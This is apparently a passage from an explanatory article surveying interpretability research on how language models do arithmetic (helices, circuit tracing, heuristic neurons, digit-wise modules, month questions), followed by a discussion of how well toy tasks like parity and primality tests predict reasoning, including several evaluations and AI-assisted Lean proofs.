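In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three pretrained models with six to eight billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. They describe a number *a* by nine values: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for periods *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair gives a point on a circle, and *a* itself gives a point on a straight line. Together, the circles and the line form a generalised helix.

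They tested this description by patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the internal values at that number with those for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The true internal values raised it by 8.34 at the best layer, the helix's approximation of them by 7.21, and a nine-term polynomial approximation by 3.09. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary with the same number of values (5.16 against 6.65), so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

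In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the final position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after the small networks that add angles by multiplying sines and cosines.

The evidence doesn't establish that the models use the Clock algorithm. "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" shows that they have a helix for each number and another for the sum, but its experiments couldn't isolate the multiplication that would lead from one to the other. Pizza networks also compute the angle of the sum, but by a different method. The helix for the sum also accounted for less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B than of the other two models.

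### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers traced a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method. Researchers first train a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers, made of units called features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then follow how the features affect one another on a given prompt and check the result by changing the corresponding values in the original model.

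For 36 + 59, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found two parallel paths.

1. The rough path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding a number near 57 activates one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates one for a sum near 92.
2. The exact path finds the last digit. Features detect that the numbers end in 6 and 9, and a "lookup table" feature for that combination activates one for sums ending in 5.
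3. The two results combine. The numbers ending in 5 closest to 92 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away, so the answer is 95.

People carry a 1 when they add these numbers on paper, but the model's paths have no such step. Instead, the rough estimate determines the tens digit by favouring 95 over 85, which always gives the right number if the estimate is off by less than 5. The exact path performs addition modulo 10, although its lookup features resemble a memorised table of one-digit sums more than a rotation.

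The same lookup feature was also active in texts with no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore reuses this part of its addition method even when the text doesn't present an addition problem.

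When asked how it got 95, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It presumably learned that explanation from text, separately from the method it uses. The traced method is also uncertain, because the replacement model copies Claude imperfectly and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Many small rules

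Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than by memorising sums or following a general algorithm. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama 3 8B, 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic behaviour.

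Many of these neurons respond to a numerical pattern and raise the scores of answers that fit it. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern.

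Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems where the rule applies by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems, partly because several rules support each answer. However, the researchers chose the rule categories, and they assigned a neuron to a rule if its activity overlapped with the expected pattern by more than 60%.

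### One digit at a time

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that the neurons are organised on a larger scale. "Modular" in their title refers to separable parts of the calculation, not remainders. They looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one position, then copied that activity from one sum to another.

For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying only the units neurons from the second sum to the first should change the first answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, this kind of swap raised the probability of the expected answer by 31 percentage points for units, 23 for tens and 46 for hundreds. The next table shows how often the model's answer changed to the expected one.

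| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

This is good evidence that the models handle the digit positions partly separately, even though each three-digit number is a single token. But most swaps failed in the largest model, and the groups of neurons are large: in Llama 3 8B, they contain about 60% of the feed-forward neurons in the relevant layers.

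Most of the experiments used sums without carries. When Baeumel and colleagues copied the neurons for the units digit from a sum with a carry, the units digit usually changed but the tens digit didn't go up by one, so carries must come from somewhere else. A rough estimate of the answer's size, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, could supply them, but nobody has shown this in these models.

### How these accounts fit together

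The accounts describe different levels of the same computation, so they conflict less than their titles suggest. For example, a neuron that responds to even answers follows a simple rule and also responds to a wave with period 2. Baeumel and colleagues found such a neuron in the units group, and one that responds to answers from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. They suggest that many of the rules are parts of the calculation for a single digit, though they examined only a small sample of neurons.

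A model can also be running an algorithm even if its individual neurons follow crude rules. In the small networks that add modulo a prime, a single neuron raises the scores of some wrong answers, and only the total over many neurons is reliable. The important difference between these networks and large language models is how well the parts work together. Nanda and colleagues' network was right on every possible input, while in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test Llama 3.1 8B made mistakes on 2% of problems that added two numbers below 100. Nikankin and colleagues found that the rules also applied to problems the model got wrong, but raised the right answer's score slightly less than on problems it got right.

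### Months without a clock

Questions about months, such as which month comes six months after August, are the closest comparison with the small networks because they amount to addition modulo 12. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months on a circle, so it could answer this question by rotating halfway around.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that a large language model answers questions about months using ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, which is month 8, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the model's internal result for a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted total, or that total plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month. Totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both correspond to March, so the model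 hadn't yet reduced the total modulo 12.

The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, which the model also uses for weekdays, hours and plain sums. Switching them off lowered accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other feed-forward neurons in that layer lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group produces the total's angle on a circle with that period. For a total of 14, the group with period 5 points to 4 and the group with period 20 points to 14.

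This is very similar to how a small network combines several circles, except that the periods come from decimal notation instead of the task. The model must then convert the total to a month, a step Feucht and colleagues didn't explain. Many errors seem to arise in that step. For questions the model got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, it had still computed the right total in 63% of tests.

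Fine-tuning on month questions doesn't seem to change the method. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reports that it strengthened the waves with decimal periods but not the others. A small network trained from scratch has no existing method to improve, so it learns circles that fit its modulus.

 The comparison in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) covered every period from 2 to 60, including 12.

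### One representation for several operations

Baeumel and colleagues found that addition and subtraction use largely different neurons in Llama 3 8B. Of the 100 neurons most sensitive to a digit position, the two operations shared only 9% to 20% on average. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, October 2026) showed that the results of the two operations can still have a common format in Google's Gemma 4 12B.

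Researchers gave a model sums and subtractions with answers below 100, either as text or as images of the text. For each combination of operation and format, they found 22 directions in the residual stream along which swapping the model's internal values usually swapped its answer. Directions learned for one operation had 77% of the normal effect on the other. For the same operation, directions learned for one format had 53% of the normal effect on the other, or 91% after rotation and rescaling. The model therefore arranges numbers in much the same way in each case, though the orientation can differ.

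Gemma 4 writes its answers one digit at a time. Nine of the 22 directions mainly control the digit it is about to write, and the other 13 affect the digit after that. When Juan and colleagues set the nine directions to values for 52 and the other 13 to values for 57, the model usually wrote 57. In 69% of such tests, the second digit matched the value set in the 13 directions.

Juan and colleagues conclude that the model works out the whole answer before writing any of it. Two-digit answers can't quite establish this, because a model that looks only one digit ahead would also have the whole answer. In an older model, Gemma 2 9B, Baeumel and colleagues found no neurons sensitive to the units digit when the model was about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer.

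The results also show limits to the wave-based account. In Gemma 4, the 11 directions that best matched waves had only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma 4 measurements were taken at layer 43 of 48, where the model is already preparing to output a digit, so waves may matter more in earlier layers.

### Does pretraining show grokking?

A small network usually trains on one operation with one modulus, repeating the same examples thousands of times. A language model trains on arithmetic problems scattered through other text, with many operations and no fixed modulus, and most passages typically appear only a few times. The language model therefore has less opportunity to memorise a small set of problems long before it learns a general method.

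Two studies that followed arithmetic through pretraining found gradual progress. In the transformer that Fu and colleagues trained on text, the waves and the classifier's ability to read remainders developed smoothly. Nikankin and colleagues examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved between steps 23,000 and 143,000. The rule neurons found in the final version appeared gradually, and those already present in earlier versions accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' contribution there. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced a different mechanism.

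These results don't rule out grokking in pretraining. The earliest version examined that was good at arithmetic came from step 23,000, so the study could have missed a sudden change before then. Neither study compared accuracy on sums in the training data with accuracy on sums outside it, which is necessary to detect a delay between memorising and generalising. A model could also begin to generalise suddenly on different skills at different times while its average performance improves smoothly.

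A large network can grok if its training data are narrow enough. In the addition experiments where every number had its own token, Fu and colleagues trained the models on about 500,000 different sums, repeating each roughly 1,000 times. Of the two runs with one common optimiser, one grokked and the other never generalised.

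## How well do these tasks predict reasoning in general?

Parity and modular arithmetic tasks are good predictors of what a transformer can do in a single pass, and so of when written steps will help, but they are poor predictors of most of what people mean by reasoning. A network that adds modulo 113 never has to decide what to work out, look for missing facts or recover from a bad idea. Current AI systems show this gap, since they have solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems but still sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a picture.

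### What the small tasks predicted correctly

The case for these tasks is that they isolate the ability to learn a rule and apply it to new inputs. A large model that fails an exam question may lack a fact, misread the wording or make an arithmetic mistake, and its score doesn't show which. Failure on a task like parity has far fewer possible explanations, and theorists can prove results about such tasks. Their main prediction was that models would be unable to solve long tasks in a single pass when each step depends on the one before, and that writing out the steps would help.

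*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small and large models. Each model receives a list of reorderings of some objects and must give their combined effect. Parity is the simplest version, with two objects that each item in the list either swaps or leaves alone. A harder version uses the 60 reorderings of five objects that take an even number of swaps. If that version is outside TC0, as most theorists believe, no transformer can do better than guessing in a single pass once the list is long enough.

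Small transformers trained to write the running result solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the written steps before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Transformers trained without written steps did well on short lists but failed on long ones, and extra layers only increased the length at which they failed.

He, Fan and colleagues then erased the steps that open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters had written for two sets of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing everything.

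This fits the prediction, but less closely than the results on small transformers do. Nobody knows how well a single pass could do on these problems, and erasing the steps also erases the answer if the model has already written it. When only the beginning of the text was kept, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer.

Theory also predicts how much a model has to write. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) studied an idealised transformer that can pass only a limited amount of information from earlier text to later text at each step. They proved that it must write a number of tokens at least proportional to a string's length to decide whether the string has more ones than zeros. On this task and two others, the number of tokens OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote grew roughly in proportion to the length, and the model did much worse when its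 reasoning was tightly limited.

But this theory reverses Hahn and Rofin's ranking, in which average sensitivity makes parity hard and majority easy. To continue computing parity after reading 1101, a network needs to pass on only one bit, which records that the number of ones so far is odd. For majority, it needs to pass on how many more ones than zeros it has read, which is two here and can grow with the length of the string. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore class parity as easy and majority as hard.

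Both theories may be right, because one describes a limit on how much information can travel and the other describes a limit on how sharply the output can respond to a single bit. To predict which everyday problems will be hard for a model, you would have to know which limit matters for them, and the toy tasks don't show this.

Written steps can also hurt performance. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned language models to judge whether statements in propositional logic are true. Some models learned to write a proof before answering, and others learned to answer directly. They trained every model on statements with short proofs, then tested it on statements that needed longer ones.

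Writing a proof generally helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short, but it hurt when the statements were all of one narrow kind and the proofs were long. On versions of the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole), a model with seven billion parameters scored up to 50 points higher when it answered directly instead of writing a proof.

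Liu and colleagues' transformers, by contrast, kept perfect accuracy on longer parity strings when they wrote out the states. The proof-writing models generally made fewer outright errors than the models that answered directly, but on long proofs they often failed to reach an answer. They had learned from proofs supplied by a program, so models that learn to reason by trial and error may behave differently. Still, writing out the steps won't always help with a task that needs many of them.

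### What the tasks leave out

The tasks in the earlier sections leave out much of what everyday reasoning involves. To work out whether there will be enough chairs for dinner, you have to find out who is coming, decide whether the baby needs a chair, and remember the two folding chairs in the cellar. The subtraction at the end is the easy part. In the tasks, only the equivalent of that subtraction remains, because the experimenter has already fixed the rule, put all the relevant information in the input, and chosen the notation.

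These tasks leave out some parts of reasoning, including search. Primality comes closest to requiring it, because a composite number has factors to find, but trial division works through a list of candidates known in advance. The 24 game does require search, because the player has to combine four numbers to make 24 and no simple procedure leads straight to the answer. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, for example, one solution is (7 − 8/8) × 4.

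*Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) found that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, solved 73% of such puzzles but only 27% of a harder set. Each individual sum in the game is trivial, so a test of arithmetic would not have predicted the drop. (Newer models may do much better.)

These tasks also don't test whether a model can combine skills. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys studies in which models could solve two problems separately but failed when one problem used the answer to the other. The survey also covers reasoning about social norms, physical objects and other people's beliefs, none of which has an obvious counterpart in arithmetic with remainders.

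It is reasonable to experiment on small tasks that deliberately leave things out. Biologists study fruit flies without claiming that flies get human diseases in the same way. But applying results from small tasks to other tasks requires further evidence.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) takes this too far by classifying ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, as a form of sparse parity. It cites Hahn's theorem as proof that transformers can't compute parity "regardless of scale". But the theorem covers only hard attention, which real transformers don't use, and sparse parity is much easier than the parity of a whole string. The models also did well on ARC-Challenge without written steps, which would be surprising if the task required computing parity and transformers couldn't do it.

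### The GPT-4 prime test

Even a task with unambiguous answers can give misleading results. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. At first they asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and told it to think step by step. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%. Confino (2023) reported this in Fortune as a fall from 98% to 2% on a simple maths problem.

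Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and 0% by always answering "composite". When they tested 500 composite numbers instead, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. They argued that only the default answer had changed and that neither version was checking whether the numbers were prime.

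Chen and colleagues added 500 composites of their own in a revised version of the paper.

| Numbers tested | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 random composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The June version labeled nearly every number composite, as Kapoor and Narayanan had found. But the March version looks much better here than in their test, where it got hardly any composites right.

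Small factors probably explain the difference. Kapoor and Narayanan used only composites with no factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Only about 5% of composites between 1,000 and 20,000 meet this condition. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same range, where 67% of composites are multiples of 2 or 5. A model that used only the last digit would therefore correctly classify about 67% of the composites and all the primes, or 84% overall, the same accuracy as GPT-4 in March.

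This match doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the last digit, but its written steps suggest that it did little more. For 19,997, it listed the primes from 3 to 139 and wrote that none of them divided the number, without doing any of the divisions. For 4,323, it wrote that dividing by 3 gives 1,441 with a remainder, although 3 × 1,441 = 4,323.

The steps did help the March version, however. Its accuracy fell to 59.6% when Chen and colleagues asked for just a yes or no. The steps may have helped because they usually began by checking whether the number was even. The June version mostly did not follow the instruction to think step by step. Its replies averaged four characters, and the instruction made no difference to its accuracy.

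The older GPT-3.5 seemed to improve over the same period, from 49.6% to 76.2%, but part of the improvement came from the later version putting its answer last. The March version tended to write "No" before reasoning, so it could conclude that a number was prime and still get the question wrong.

GPT-4's behaviour changed between March and June, but the test doesn't show that it lost an ability. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed prompt sensitivity and construct validity (whether a test measures what it is meant to measure) among the main problems in evaluating language models. Both problems affected this test. Adding composite numbers revealed the model's default answer, but a model could still classify many random composites correctly by checking only the last digit.

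### Newer models on easy tasks

Large models can still fail at very short parity problems if they have to answer at once. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) tested every input of a task in order of size until the model made a mistake. GPT-5.2 got the parity of every string of up to four bits right, but answered that 11000 has an odd number of ones. It also answered 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414.

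The title makes the result sound worse than it is. A single error among the 32 five-bit strings is enough to limit the score to four. The prompt's wording also affected one smaller model, whose largest error-free multiplication table ranged from 26 to 43 depending on the prompt. Sato also gave the model no tools. A one-line program computes parity perfectly, although Sato points out that a model may not run one for a problem that looks easy.

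Written steps don't guarantee success either. GPT-5.2's reasoning version often judged an 11-character string of brackets to be balanced, even though balanced brackets come in pairs and 11 is odd.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 new questions that are easy for people, such as sorting a list, following a simple rule or counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The models could reason at length but couldn't use tools.

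Cutting the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reduced its score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 97.5% to 55.1%, as we would expect from the work on parity. On questions about images, its score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. (These scores require the model to be right every time, as explained below.) The small drop on images shows a weakness that parity tasks don't test, because a model that misperceives an image can't correct the mistake by writing more. About 73% of all wrong answers came from errors in visual perception.

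These results also make one conclusion of the survey by Song and colleagues look dated. The survey, which relies mostly on studies from 2025 or earlier, describes reliable counting as out of reach for current models and arithmetic as a fundamental weakness. The best model in the newer test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 98.3% on the mathematical and rule-following questions, although counting objects in images is still a common source of errors.

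The survey also mentions a dispute over the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. A 2025 study found that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed as such puzzles got larger, and a critic replied that the design of the test may have lowered the scores unfairly. With 15 discs, the puzzle takes at least 32,767 moves, so a model that has to list them all can fail even if its method is correct.

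A task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for models. In an early version of the question set, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people.

### Hard proofs and easy mistakes

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude and that it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies that the statement and the proof are correct.

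Claude's transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the limits on a single pass apply to it too. They didn't prevent the proof, because such a system can use more than one pass. To find the parity of a long string, for example, it can write out the running parities or run a program.

An earlier result illustrates how much work can be involved. The Riemann hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. In August 2026, a Claude model raised the share proved to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model tried 650 ideas without success, then coordinated about 60 subagents, and produced 31 million tokens in all.

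These systems also do much of what the small tasks leave out. According to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days, which involved proving 30,300 theorems. The agents had to define concepts and choose which intermediate results to prove. Training a network on parity or modular addition tests neither ability, so performance on those tasks would not have been a good basis for predicting the agents' success.

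The proofs also don't show that such models are reliable on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into families of four similar ones and ran each question six times. They then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | One question, one try | Four questions, four tries each |
|---|---|---|
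| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

Rare errors lower the stricter score sharply. If a model's only mistake in a family is in one of its six runs on a single question, the chance that four runs drawn from those six are all correct is 5/15, so its score for the family drops from 100% to 33%. Across all the models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time.

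The researchers chose questions that at least one model had failed, so the scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the single-try scores of all three models in the table.

Occasional errors matter less when something can catch them. The proof checker Lean, for example, rejects faulty proofs, so a system can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts will produce at least one correct proof more than 99% of the time. But a system that gets an easy task right 99% of the time, with nothing to check its answers, has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 such tasks without a mistake.
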